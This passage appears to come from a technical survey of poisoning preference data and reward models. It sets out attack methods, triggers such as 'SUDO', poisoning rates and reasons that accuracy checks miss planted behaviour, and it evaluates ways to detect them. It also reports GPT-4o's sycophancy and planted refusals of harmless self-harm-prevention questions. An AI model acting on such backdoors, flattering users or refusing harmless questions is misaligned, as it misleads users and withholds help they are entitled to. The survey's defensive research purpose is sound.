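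### The same attack on 22 models

The choice of language model can matter more than the choice of training method. For the benchmark *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (ICML 2025) ran identical attacks on 22 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. They used DPO for the main experiments and the ordinary question "What do you think?" as the trigger.

In one attack, Fu and colleagues tried to make language models mention Tesla, Trump, Starbucks or immigration. They used GPT-4o-mini to work the term into good answers from HH-RLHF, then ranked the rewritten answers above the rejected ones. These corrupted comparisons made up 3% of the data, or about 4,800 of 160,800 comparisons. They measured success as the increase, relative to a clean model, in the share of answers that mention the term when the trigger is present. Averaged over the four terms, the increase ranged from 0.7 percentage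 points for Yi-1.5 9B to 82 for Qwen-1.5 14B.

Larger models were not reliably safer, as the averages for six model series show.

| Series | Average success in percentage points, by number of parameters |
|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 | 0.5B: 8; 1.5B: 29; 3B: 16; 7B: 31; 14B: 78; 32B: 54 |
| Qwen-1.5 | 4B: 37; 14B: 82 |
| OLMo | 1B: 10; 7B: 15 |
| Llama 2 | 7B: 67; 13B: 12 |
| Gemma 2 | 2B: 11; 9B: 9 |
| Yi-1.5 | 6B: 2; 9B: 0.7 |

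Success rates for a single model can differ widely from these averages. Llama 3 8B had a success rate of 86 points for Trump but 6 for Tesla. When Fu and colleagues replaced the trigger with the word "SUDO", the rate for Tesla rose from 6 to 97, but with "please" it rose only to 7. Triggers that looked out of place generally worked better, presumably because the model could more easily distinguish them from ordinary text. A model that resists one combination of name and trigger may therefore be vulnerable to another.

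In the benchmark's other attack, the corrupted comparisons ranked a less helpful, truthful, honest or obedient answer first whenever the trigger was present. They made up 5% of UltraFeedback, about 3,100 of its 61,966 comparisons. Fu and colleagues measured the damage with a public reward model that scores each quality separately. Llama 3.1 8B's helpfulness score fell from 64 to about 6. Honesty was much harder to damage, and no model's honesty score fell by more than 12 points.

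The study also varied the poisoning rate between 0.01% and 5% and fitted a log-linear relation, in which the logarithm of the frequency f of a name rises in a straight line with the poisoning rate r. For Tesla and Llama 3 8B, the fit is

log f = 143.37r − 7.41

so each extra percentage point of corruption multiplies the number of mentions by about four. Fu and colleagues take this to mean that even a minimal amount of poisoned data can change a model substantially. The equation suggests something closer to the opposite. It puts the frequency at 0.06% with no corruption, 0.25% at a poisoning rate of 1%, 4.5% at 3% and 79% at 5%, so small attacks do very little and the effect builds up late.

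The relation also cannot hold everywhere. For Trump and the same model, the fit predicts mentions in almost 190% of answers at a 3% corruption rate. For Tesla and Qwen-1.5 14B, it predicts 6%, but the main experiment found 65%. The relation may describe the early growth of some attacks, but a developer could not use it to calculate a safe level of corruption.

Some planted behaviours also appear with triggers that were not in the training data. Fu and colleagues added the years 2022 and 2023 to clean prompts and 2024 and 2025 to corrupted ones. Qwen-1.5 14B then had a helpfulness score of about 63 for every year from 2020 to 2023 and below 20 for every year from 2024 to 2027. It had apparently learned a cutoff between 2023 and 2024. Version numbers gave a similar result. When the trigger was "What do you think?", rewording it weakened the attack, but "What are your thoughts?" still lowered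 Llama 3 8B's helpfulness by 19 points, compared with 48 for the original wording.

Changing the preference-learning method gave limited protection. In a test on Llama 2 7B, replacing DPO with IPO reduced the average damage from 30 to 23 points. Chowdhury and colleagues' correction for random label noise reduced it only to 29, which is consistent with its failure against deliberately chosen label flips.

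### Votes from ordinary users

The attackers in these experiments could alter stored comparisons, which chatbot users can't do. The attacker in *LLM Hypnosis* avoids the sampling problem by asking the model to pick at random between a true statement and a false one, then voting for the false one whenever it comes up. The vote looks like any other feedback, so a provider that periodically retrains on user votes would train on it.

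The main experiments trained Zephyr 7B with KTO, a method that learns from separate upvotes and downvotes instead of comparisons. The attacker supplied 200 of the 2,000 training examples and used them to promote an invented animal. Before the attack, the model chose the false statement about the animal in 5% of two-option questions. Afterwards it did so in 51%, or 65% if the attacker had also included the target question in the prompt. Guessing would give 50%, so the attack without the target question mostly removed the model's preference for the truth.

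Answers to open-ended questions were much harder to influence. When asked what the animal was, the model reverted to its original kind of answer in all the smaller experiments. Even when the attacker supplied 5,000 of 10,000 examples, only 16% of answers contained the false claim. Insecure programming habits were easier to plant, appearing in 60% of open-ended coding answers after 200 corrupted examples. The team suggests that strengthening something a model already does is easier than teaching it a new fact that contradicts what it knows.

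In the same study, 100 corrupted examples among 10,000 clean ones led the model to choose the target, a false financial headline, in 73% of two-option questions, up from 34% without an attack. The team conclude that success depends mainly on the number of corrupted examples rather than their share, because feedback on unrelated subjects does little to counteract the attack. We would expect the same in the medicine example if a developer added comparisons about other things. The team did not test the effect of adding honest feedback about the headline itself.

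With DPO, the same attack on the invented animal produced the false claim in only 11% of answers to two-option questions and 5% of open-ended answers. These effects are several times smaller than those with KTO, although the paper describes them as comparable, so the strongest results may not carry over to training on comparisons.

### Attacks on more than one stage

An attacker may be able to corrupt the example answers that a model learns to imitate, in addition to the comparisons. Attacking the imitation stage is easier: when Fu and colleagues moved their attack there, average success for Phi-2, a small model from Microsoft, rose from 4 to 86 points. But later preference training can suppress what the model has learned, so an attack's result depends on the rest of the training process.

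Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, using Llama 3 8B and three Qwen3 models. They took 4,500 examples of a model refusing harmful requests and corrupted some so that the model complied when the prompt contained a trigger phrase. They then flipped the labels on HH-RLHF comparisons that contained the same phrase. They measured success as the share of harmful test questions containing the trigger that the final model answered harmfully, as judged by hand.

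Corrupting 90 refusal examples, or 2% of them, gave the attack a success rate above 90% before preference training. DPO or PPO on clean data then reduced that rate to nearly zero. The DPO results for the smallest model show how the two attacks combine.

| Corrupted refusal examples | Corrupted comparisons | Success after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| up to 4% (180) | none | 0% |
| none | 1.5% (about 640) | 93% |
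| none | 2% (about 850) | 100% |
| 0.5% (about 22) | 1% (about 425) | 100% |
| 2% (90) | 0.5% (about 210) | 61% |

Sanderson and colleagues compare attacks by adding the two percentages, which understates the benefit of splitting the corruption between refusal examples and comparisons. There are far fewer refusal examples than comparisons, so 0.5% plus 1% is only about 450 corrupted items, whereas 1.5% of the comparisons alone is about 640.

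With PPO, corrupting the comparisons alone had almost no effect on the language model, even at 5%, and the effect of corrupting the refusals alone did not last. Corrupting both succeeded in every model except the smallest. A likely reason is that imitation training makes the model write some harmful answers after the trigger, which the corrupted reward model can then reward.

This conflicts with Rando and Tramèr, whose trigger worked at the same rate. Their main experiments also put the corrupted data into the imitation stage, but they state that the attack works without this. The starting models may explain the difference. Sanderson and colleagues used models that had been trained on thousands of refusals and would rarely have written a harmful answer for PPO to reward. The newer result is also hard to interpret because its chart is labelled with the name of the smallest model, which the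 text describes as entirely resistant to the PPO attack.

A clean training stage between two corrupted ones can stop them from reinforcing each other. When Llama 3 8B went through corrupted imitation training, clean DPO and then PPO with a corrupted reward model, DPO largely removed the planted behaviour and PPO did not bring it back. Behaviour planted during DPO did persist through PPO with a corrupted reward model. Two attackers who used different triggers also gained little from each other, and when a prompt contained both triggers, the one from the later stage dominated. The danger is greatest when one attacker, or a coordinated group, can corrupt several datasets.

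### Where no preference labels enter

Some training needs no preference labels. A program can check whether a mathematical answer is correct or whether code passes its tests, and reinforcement learning can use the result as the reward. Sanderson and colleagues describe this for group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which a model writes several answers to each prompt and learns from how their scores compare. If a fixed rule assigns the scores, corrupted preference labels cannot affect this training.

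The protection comes from scoring answers with a rule, not from GRPO itself, which can also use scores from a reward model trained on comparisons. It covers only the training stage that uses the rule. A behaviour planted earlier, through imitation or DPO, might survive training on mathematics and code that never includes the trigger. Sanderson and colleagues left GRPO out of their experiments, but they cite work in which answers generated by untrusted computers poisoned GRPO training.

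Preference labels remain useful where no program can decide which answer is better, as with tone, helpfulness, the quality of a long report and many decisions about when to refuse. A program could check whether an answer about a medicine contains a particular warning, but somebody would first have to decide that the warning belongs there and write the rule. Nobody writes rules for most such details, so the developer relies on annotators to prefer the better answer.

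## Why overall reward-model accuracy misses targeted corruption

Developers judge a reward model mainly by its overall accuracy on held-out comparisons. That accuracy can stay the same, or even rise, when the model has reversed its rankings on one topic or in response to one word. The fault may affect too few held-out comparisons to change the average, or the held-out labels may contain the same errors as the training labels.

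### How the average hides a slice

Suppose a slice makes up a share s of the held-out comparisons, and corruption changes accuracy only on that slice. Then

fall in overall accuracy = s × fall in accuracy on the slice

Suppose a reward model ranks 73% of held-out comparisons correctly. Corruption lowers its accuracy to 28% on a slice that makes up 0.5% of the test set, the same share as the medicine comparisons in the earlier example. The 45-point fall on the slice lowers overall accuracy by 0.005 × 45, or about 0.23 percentage points.

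Chance alone moves the figure by more than that. The standard error of an accuracy p measured on n comparisons is √(p(1 − p)/n). For 73% accuracy on 2,200 comparisons, the size of Rando and Tramèr's test set, it is 0.95 percentage points. If a developer tests two models on separate sets of this size, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is about 1.3 points.

To detect the fall reliably, the developer needs a much larger test set. A common standard is a test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time when the models are equally accurate, and catches a real fall 80% of the time. The number of comparisons per model is then

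n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / d²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies and d is the difference between them. For a fall of 0.225 points, n is about 480,000, which is twelve times the size of the whole training set in the medicine example. With 2,200 comparisons, the test would flag the corrupted model only 7% of the time, barely more often than it would flag a clean one.

| Slice's share of the test set | Fall in overall accuracy, in points | Test comparisons needed per model |
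|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.23 | 480,000 |
| 1% | 0.45 | 121,000 |
| 5% | 2.3 | 4,900 |
| 10% | 4.5 | 1,300 |
| 25% | 11.3 | 210 |

Overall accuracy can reveal an attack on a broad topic, because the number of test comparisons needed to detect the attack falls roughly with the square of the topic's share of the data. When Entezami and Naseh's software flipped every comparison about hate speech, a quarter of the dataset, one reward model's overall accuracy fell by 6.6 points, which a careful developer could notice.

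Testing both models on the same comparisons also helps, because only the pairs they rank differently add noise. But separately trained models differ on many pairs, and if they disagree on 11.3%, as two of the models in *Aligning to Illusions* did, the developer would still need about 138,000 comparisons to detect a fall of 0.225 points. The calculation also assumes that the developer has a clean model for comparison. A developer who received corrupted data from the start has only a rough idea of what accuracy to expect.

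### Reward models that reverse at a trigger

A secret trigger is an extreme case. An ordinary test set doesn't contain it, so the slice's share is zero, and the formula predicts no fall in overall accuracy however badly the model behaves when the trigger appears.

Rando and Tramèr tested each reward model on about 2,200 held-out comparisons, then added the trigger to every prompt and tested it again, keeping the original labels. Each cell in the table gives accuracy without the trigger, then with it. The attacker corrupted either random comparisons, those with the clearest difference in harmfulness, or only those from conversations about murder.

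| Poisoning rate | Comparisons corrupted | 7B, random choice | 7B, clearest pairs | 7B, murder only | 13B, random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 73.1 / 73.3 | – | – | 76.6 / 76.3 |
| 0.5% | 212 | 74.5 / 42.5 | 73.9 / 49.1 | 74.8 / 54.4 | 75.0 / 45.1 |
| 1% | about 425 | 74.6 / 42.3 | 73.4 / 43.7 | 73.6 / 36.3 | 75.8 / 42.0 |
| 3% | about 1,280 | 74.1 / 38.2 | 73.3 / 29.0 | 73.7 / 30.2 | 76.4 / 29.5 |
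| 4% | about 1,700 | 74.0 / 30.4 | 73.6 / 29.1 | 73.3 / 28.2 | 76.0 / 31.4 |
| 5% | about 2,130 | 74.4 / 28.2 | 73.3 / 28.1 | 74.5 / 29.2 | 77.0 / 28.7 |
| 10% | about 4,250 | 74.1 / 27.2 | 74.1 / 26.9 | – | 75.2 / 28.4 |

With 212 randomly chosen comparisons corrupted, the smaller model's accuracy fell by more than 30 points when the trigger was present, while its ordinary accuracy rose from 73.1% to 74.5%. With 10% of comparisons corrupted, its accuracy was 27.2% with the trigger and 74.1% without it. Reversing every ranking made by the uncorrupted model would give an accuracy of 26.9% (100 − 73.1), so the trigger caused an almost complete reversal.

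All 17 corrupted 7B models scored higher on ordinary prompts than the clean one, by 0.2 to 1.7 points. The corruption is unlikely to have improved them, and the clean model's score was probably a little low by chance. Five of the six corrupted 13B models scored below the clean one, by up to 1.6 points. Scores did not rise or fall steadily with the poisoning rate at either size. Someone who saw only the scores on ordinary prompts could not pick out the clean models.

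The honest labels don't conflict with the corrupted labels on examples containing the trigger, so the reward model can learn both. Randomly flipping 10% of the labels, by contrast, usually lowers accuracy slightly. A targeted attack can therefore look less harmful on overall accuracy than careless labeling that corrupts the same share of labels.

In the single-topic experiment, the attacker put the trigger only into conversations about murder. About 425 corrupted comparisons still lowered the reward model's accuracy to 36.3% on a triggered test set covering the full range of subjects, so the reward model must have applied the reversal to other subjects too, which the language model hardly did.

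Checking margins on ordinary prompts would not have revealed the corruption either. As the poisoning rate rose, the pairs that the reward model ranked most confidently without the trigger became the ones it reversed most strongly when the trigger was added.

Attacks without a trigger can be just as hard to detect. Wu and colleagues measured test accuracy in every domain where they promoted or demoted a single item. They describe the loss of accuracy as minimal for language-model safety data and small for Amazon reviews. In the robot tasks it was limited, especially when the attacker flipped between 1% and 5% of labels. They had not designed any of the attacks to avoid detection.

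Overall accuracy also dilutes the effect of targeted corruption, because few test comparisons involve the target or anything like it. If comparisons like the 90 or so flipped in the safety data make up 0.3% of the test set, getting all of them wrong would lower overall accuracy by at most 0.3 percentage points.

High accuracy also does not mean that a model is hard to corrupt. On the Amazon reviews, the neural network was easier to corrupt than the linear model, even though it was slightly more accurate on test data (92.3% versus 91.5%).

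### When the held-out labels are corrupted too

So far we have assumed that the test labels are uncorrupted. But if a developer splits off the held-out set after an attacker has corrupted the data, the planted labels end up in both the training set and the test set. A reward model that has learned the attacker's preference then scores higher on the test because its answers match the planted labels.

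Let a be the model's accuracy on a slice judged by honest labels, and let c be the share of the slice's held-out labels that the attacker has reversed. If the reversed labels fall equally on pairs the model ranks well and pairs it ranks badly, the developer will measure

a(1 − c) + (1 − a)c

When the trigger is secret, every comparison that contains it comes from the attacker, so c = 1 and the measured accuracy is 1 − a. The 7B model with 28.2% accuracy at a 5% poisoning rate would score 71.8%, close to the clean model's 73.3%. Even a developer who examined comparisons containing the trigger would see a normal result. Rando and Tramèr could see the drop in accuracy only because they kept the original labels when they added the trigger to the test prompts.

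In the medicine example, suppose the attacker flips all 200 comparisons and the developer then holds out a tenth of the dataset, about 4,000 comparisons, 20 of them about the medicine. A reward model that always prefers the answer without the warning matches all 20 labels. One that always prefers the warning matches none of them, which lowers its overall accuracy by 0.5 percentage points. A developer who trains several reward models and keeps the most accurate is therefore slightly more likely to keep a corrupted one.

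If the attacker reverses only 60% of the labels on the medicine, a reward model that always prefers responses without the warning scores 60% on the slice, and a sound one scores 40%. The 60% looks like a normal score on a difficult topic where annotators disagree.

The same problem arises without an attacker when the evaluation shares a flaw with the training signal. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) describes language models trained to balance helpfulness against harmlessness, with a reward model for each. On HH-RLHF prompts, models weighted heavily towards harmlessness refused innocent questions, such as one about the health benefits of yogurt. The harmlessness reward model used in training gave these refusals good scores, but a separate reward model not used in training penalised them.

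The flaw did not show on the BeaverTails dataset because its prompts are genuinely harmful and refusing them is correct. Independent judgments are therefore of little use unless the test also includes prompts on which the flaw leads to wrong answers.

### How much of a benchmark concerns one topic

Public benchmarks use labels from outside the developer's own data, which removes the problem of a shared source. But they are small and cover broad skills. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the standard tests, which has 1,865 prompts in six domains. For most prompts, the reward model must score the one good answer above three bad ones, so guessing would get 25% right. The overall result is the plain average of the six domain scores, so a prompt in a small domain counts for more than one in a large domain.

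| Domain | What it tests | Prompts | Effect of one prompt on the overall score, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | Spotting false statements | 475 | 0.04 |
| Precise instruction following | Obeying exact constraints, such as avoiding a letter | 160 | 0.10 |
| Maths | Recognising correct solutions | 183 | 0.09 |
| Safety | Refusing or complying as appropriate | 450 | 0.04 |
| Focus | Preferring answers that stay on the question | 495 | 0.03 |
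| Ties | Treating equally good answers alike | 102 | about 0.16 |

About 70% of the prompts come from previously unreleased conversations between people and chatbots. That makes the test realistic, but any one medicine, company or political question will appear in very few prompts, if any. A topic that made up 0.5% of the prompts would appear in nine of them. If all nine were in the factuality domain and the model's accuracy on them fell by 45 points, its overall score would fall by about 0.14 points. That is much smaller than the standard error from the choice of prompts, which is roughly 1.1 points for the best model in the study, which scored 84.1.

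Even a prompt on the right subject may not reveal the fault, because the bad answers in the factuality domain contain errors, while an answer that leaves out a medicine's main risk may contain none. To detect the fault, the benchmark would need a pair of answers in which only one includes the warning.

Other benchmarks have similar limits. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) still uses RewardBench 2 as a main test, alongside the original RewardBench (2,984 cases) and RM-Bench (1,327). *Reason Only When Needed* (2026) reports that the larger RMB has 25,845 instances across 49 applications, or about 530 per application. If a reward model scored 73% on RMB, the standard error would be 0.28 percentage points, which is still larger than the fall in the first example.

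Running several benchmarks adds less information than one might hope. Across 17 reward models, Malik and colleagues found that RewardBench 2 scores had a correlation of 0.96 with RM-Bench scores and 0.97 with scores on the original RewardBench. Some of the models were deliberately bad, which raises the correlations, but the benchmarks evidently measure much the same general ability.

A reward model can also score well on a benchmark because its training data overlaps with the benchmark's prompts. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) notes that the makers of one popular training set, with about 80,000 comparisons, removed 4,957 pairs that overlapped with RewardBench prompts. That overlap may have been accidental, but a supplier who wanted developers to adopt a dataset would have a motive to create such overlap deliberately.

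### Poisoned data that raises the score

An attacker can use a good benchmark result to advertise corrupted data. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026) built datasets that both improve a model's benchmark score and plant a hidden behaviour. They tested three tasks, two small language models and five ways for the corrupted data to reach training. The score rose in all 30 combinations, and the planted behaviour appeared on 82% to 100% of test inputs designed to trigger it.

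The main experiments trained language models to imitate answers and used no comparisons between answers. They are still relevant to reward models because developers also rely on benchmark scores when they choose preference data. The most relevant setting is where the attacker supplies training data but does not alter the benchmark.

| Task and planted behaviour | Corrupted examples | Model | Benchmark score before and after | Attack success |
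|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge: choose option A when the option letters are in brackets | 5% (1,000) | Qwen2.5 3B | 61.3 → 63.6 | 95.8% |
| | | Gemma 3 4B | 55.5 → 59.1 | 100% |
| Sentiment of tweets: call texts about AI negative | 10% (1,000) | Qwen2.5 3B | 56.5 → 73.8 | 99.7% |
| | | Gemma 3 4B | 52.0 → 72.6 | 100% |
| Sensitive but harmless questions: refuse those on preventing self-harm or overdoses | 2% (266) | Qwen2.5 3B | 53.0 → 90.3 | 91.7% |
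| | | Gemma 3 4B | 50.2 → 86.6 | 99.7% |

The useful data in the poisoned datasets can explain these gains. In the knowledge and sentiment tasks, at least 90% of the dataset was good training data, and the "before" score comes from a model without this extra training. In the harmless-question task, 12,000 of the 13,300 examples were general instruction data, the only kind of data used to train the model behind the "before" score. The attacker's dataset added 1,034 helpful answers to sensitive questions, along with the 266 planted refusals. The gains shrank at higher poisoning rates, so the corruption did reduce performance. A developer could measure that reduction only by comparing the dataset with a clean version of itself, which the attacker has no reason to provide. The developer can compare performance with and without the new data, but that comparison makes the poisoned dataset look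 beneficial.

In other experiments, the attacker also controlled the benchmark. On the knowledge and sentiment tasks, the planted answers in the test set counted as correct, and the benchmark gain generally grew as the attacker corrupted more of the test set. On the harmless-question task, the planted refusals lowered the score because helpful answers score higher. In another version, the wording of each test instruction gave away the right answer, though the test set contained no planted examples. Models that had learned this shortcut in training scored over 99% on the knowledge and sentiment benchmarks.

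The evidence on preference data is weaker. Wu, Hong and colleagues also trained two models with DPO on HH-RLHF comparisons, 10% of which favoured answers with a negative view of AI. Helpfulness scores on an untouched benchmark rose by 1.0 point for Pythia 2.8B and 18.3 points for Qwen2.5 7B. The planted opinion appeared in only 30% of Pythia's answers about AI and 7% of Qwen's, up from 1% for both.

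Yet both models had learned the corrupted comparisons almost perfectly. The share of these comparisons in which the model gave the attacker's preferred answer the higher probability rose from 6.5% to 98.7% for Pythia and from 1.3% to 99.6% for Qwen. As with several attacks described earlier, much of this preference did not carry over into what the models wrote. The team ran each configuration once, so the exact figures may vary, but neither model's benchmark gains revealed the attack.

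### What overall accuracy can reveal

Overall accuracy helps catch faults that affect a whole dataset. Heavy random noise, a bug that swaps preferred and rejected answers, and failed training all clearly lower it. Malik and colleagues trained three reward models on deliberately flipped preferences, which scored 42.0, 21.9 and 6.1 on RewardBench 2. The lowest score is far below the 25% expected from guessing, so that model had learned to prefer bad answers.

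The same study tested whether benchmark accuracy predicts how useful a reward model will be. In one test, a language model wrote 16 answers to each prompt and each of 113 reward models picked the best. The correlation between benchmark score and the quality of the chosen answers was 0.87. The other test used 17 of the reward models to train Tulu 3 8B, an open language model, with PPO. Before this training, Tulu 3 8B averaged 54.1 on nine general tasks.

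| Reward models | RewardBench 2 score | Picking the best of 16 answers | Language model after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine built on Tulu and trained on matching prompts | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Trained on flipped preferences, first model | 42.0 | 49.8 | 56.4 |
| Trained on flipped preferences, second model | 21.9 | 39.7 | 54.2 |
| Trained on flipped preferences, third model | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |
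| Three built on a different model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Two built on Tulu but trained on different prompts | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |

A very low score reliably predicted a poor result from PPO. Above about 50, a higher score made almost no difference, and the reward model that scored 49.8 produced a slightly better language model than the one that scored 68.7. The most accurate reward model, which scored 72.9, barely improved the language model. Malik and colleagues attribute this to the two models' different starting points. Both descend from Llama 3.1 8B, but the reward model was built on Meta's chat version and the language model on Tulu's. They conclude that good accuracy is necessary for RLHF but not sufficient.

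Better reward models can still lead to better language models. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), training with a newer reward model gave an average score of 38.2 on four chat benchmarks, compared with 31.6 using its predecessor. However, *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) notes in its summary of the wider literature that high accuracy on familiar data does not guarantee good behaviour after training.

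Another reason for the loose connection is that PPO also depends on the size of the margins, especially between answers that the particular language model tends to write. Targeted corruption adds a further difficulty. The nine tasks average over general skills, so a language model that had learned to leave out one medicine's warning could do well on all of them.

### A change in behaviour without an attacker

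In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, markedly sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed the company's checks.

The update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI initially assessed that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, and that user ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers. Nobody had set out to corrupt the feedback, but the ratings pushed the model in one direction, towards sycophancy.

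OpenAI's standard tests before release covered areas such as mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and the results generally looked good. None of the tests used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. The company also compared a small number of users' reactions to the update with reactions to the existing model, and these users seemed to like the update.

That trial had a weakness like that of a corrupted held-out set. OpenAI lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among its measures for such trials, and the same kind of feedback had helped cause the problem. If users reward agreement during training, they will probably reward it during testing too.

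Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The company released the update anyway, because the measurements were positive and the testers' concerns were subjective. It later called this the wrong decision, added tests for sycophancy to its release process and said such concerns could block future launches.

The account doesn't report reward-model accuracies or separate the effect of the ratings from the effects of the other changes, so it is only an analogy to targeted corruption. Sycophancy is also a broad trait that can appear in almost any conversation. OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday and saw by Sunday that something was wrong. A change confined to one medicine would affect far fewer conversations, and users who got an answer without the warning might have no reason to complain.

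## Testing one topic, behaviour or trigger at a time

A targeted fault that disappears in the overall average is easy to detect once the developer looks at the right slice. Suppose a reward model ranks 73% of held-out comparisons correctly, a figure the developer knows precisely from thousands of comparisons, but only 28% of those on one slice. The number of slice comparisons needed to detect the fall is

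n = [z_α √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z_β √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₀ − p₁)²

where p₀ = 0.73 and p₁ = 0.28. For a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of catching a real fall, z_α is 1.645 and z_β is 0.842. The two square roots are 0.444 and 0.449, so n = (0.730 + 0.378)² / 0.45² = 6.1, which rounds up to seven comparisons. Detecting the same fall through overall accuracy took about 480,000 when the slice made up 0.5% of the test set.

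A developer who tested 1,000 uncorrupted slices this way would get about 50 false alarms. The Bonferroni correction prevents this by dividing the 5% by the number of tests, which leaves 0.005% for each slice and raises z_α to 3.891. This gives n = (1.727 + 0.378)² / 0.45² = 21.9, or 22 comparisons per slice. The formula uses a normal approximation, which is rough for such small samples. An exact binomial calculation gives 8 comparisons for a single test and 26 per slice with the correction. By the same approximation, weaker faults need more comparisons.

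| Accuracy on the slice | Comparisons needed if one slice is tested | Comparisons needed per slice if 1,000 are tested |
|---|---|---|
| 28% | 7 | 22 |
| 53% | 34 | 116 |
| 63% | 130 | 456 |

It is hard to choose the slice and to get labels for it that the attacker did not touch. The developer's own held-out comparisons may be too few, and the attacker may have flipped them too, so trusted people would have to label new ones. This is little work for one medicine but a lot for every subject an attacker might care about. A thousand slices with 22 comparisons each would require 22,000 labels, more than half the size of the training set in the medicine example.

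### Accuracy by topic

The most direct test is to sort comparisons by topic and measure accuracy on each. A classifier can do the sorting, as one did in Entezami and Naseh's attack on hate-speech comparisons, but the labels have to come from trusted people.

Accuracy also varies between topics even without corruption, because people disagree more about some subjects than others. Testing each topic against the overall accuracy of 73% would therefore flag many difficult topics. It is safer to test whether a topic's accuracy is below 50%, because honest disagreement pushes accuracy towards 50%, while a reversed preference pushes it below. Detecting a true accuracy of 28% this way takes 30 comparisons when testing one topic, and 112 per topic when testing a thousand.

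A topic that is too broad hides the fault again. If the topic covers 20 medicines equally and the attacker reversed the preference on one, accuracy on the topic falls by only 2.25 points, and detecting the drop takes about 2,450 comparisons. A fault that depends on a trigger doesn't show up in any topic.

Rando and Tramèr measured accuracy on a slice they had corrupted themselves, so their experiment shows how far accuracy can fall, but not whether a developer would find the drop. Scanning a list of topics for targeted flips without knowing the target is a reasonable proposal, but none of the attack studies described so far tested it.

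### Pairs that differ in one detail

A developer can also change one detail and see whether the reward model's ranking changes. To test for bias about a company, the developer swaps its name for a competitor's in both the prompt and the answers. To test for a trait, such as a warning in an answer about a medicine, the developer scores the same answer with and without it. To test a suspected trigger, the developer adds it to the prompt and leaves both answers unchanged.

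These tests need few or no preference labels, because the developer already knows how the change should affect the score. Adding a meaningless string should not affect it, and removing a necessary warning should lower it. But someone has to think of the name, trait or string to test, and the edit must not change anything else that matters. Replacing one medicine's name with another, for instance, may also change the risks involved.

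Baumgärtner and colleagues tested their planted names this way, and the corrupted reward models stood out clearly on HH-RLHF. But the researchers knew which names to test, and their attack added comparisons instead of flipping existing ones.

For a trait such as length, a developer may not know what result to expect. After RankPoison, which did flip labels, the reward model scored the longer answer higher in 50.2% of pairs, which looks unbiased without a clean model for comparison. The version aimed at questions beginning with "How" would be easier to catch, because the longer answer scored higher in 64.8% of pairs for those questions and 44.3% for others. A developer needs about 36 pairs to detect this difference, or 130 if they try 1,000 ways of dividing the prompts. The test doesn't need human labels, since a program can count words.

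Testing with the right trigger makes the corruption easy to see. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) tested one of Rando and Tramèr's published reward models, which was trained with 10% of its comparisons poisoned. Adding the trigger reversed the model's ranking of 92.5% of the HH-RLHF test pairs it had ranked correctly, and 96.9% of such pairs built from TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions.

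But sound reward models can also reverse their rankings after edits that should not matter. In the same study, the researchers added a warning to the better answer and an endorsement to the worse one, trying up to five pairs of phrases to flip the ranking. They flipped 33–36% of correctly ranked HH-RLHF pairs for two leading reward models and 76% for an older one. A developer who tests a suspected trigger should therefore also test random strings and compare how often each reverses a ranking.

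### Margins

Random label flips shrink margins throughout the data, while targeted flips can reverse them in one slice, such as a single topic, and leave the rest almost unchanged. A developer could therefore plot the margins for each slice and look for a slice with a negative average.

Margins carry more information than a count of right and wrong rankings. If the margins follow a bell curve, their average is 0.61 standard deviations above zero at 73% accuracy and 0.58 below zero at 28%. Detecting this shift from the margins takes about 5 comparisons when testing one slice, or 16 per slice when testing a thousand, compared with 7 and 22 when using the count.

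Without trusted labels, the developer can measure the gap between two responses' scores but can't tell whether the better response scored higher. A slice whose labels are all reversed has gaps of normal size. The gaps are unusually small when the attacker's labels roughly balance the honest ones, but they are also unusually small on topics where honest people are evenly divided.

Comparing margins with and without a suspected trigger requires no labels, because swapping the two answers changes the sign of both margins. In Rando and Tramèr's reward models, the correlation between the two margins was strongly positive without poisoning and became negative as the poisoning rate rose. This is direct evidence that the test works on flipped labels, but again only if the tester knows the trigger. Scanning margins across many ordinary topics for a reversal is still only a proposal.

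### Reward models from separate groups of annotators

Another proposal is to divide the annotators into groups, train a reward model on each group's comparisons, and look for topics on which the models disagree. To do this, the developer needs to know who supplied each comparison and have enough data to train several models.

In the medicine example with 16% honest disagreement, 68 flips turn a majority of 168 to 32 for the warning into a tie. Suppose the developer splits the comparisons evenly between two groups and all 68 flips come from one annotator. That annotator's group then favours leaving out the warning by 84 to 16, and the other group favours including it by the same margin. The two reward models therefore rank the answers in opposite orders, even though the combined data looks like a controversial topic.

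The test fails if the attackers are spread evenly across the groups. With 34 flips in each group, both groups show a tie and neither model stands out. If four colluding annotators are randomly assigned to two groups, there is only a one-in-eight chance that all four end up together, though an uneven split would still leave some difference between the groups. Groups of honest annotators may also disagree because they hold different views.

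Ordinary variation between models is also a problem. Two reward models in *Aligning to Illusions* ranked 11.3% of pairs differently, which would be about 4,500 pairs in a dataset of 40,000. Among that many, two hundred suspicious disagreements would stand out only if they shared a topic or a word.

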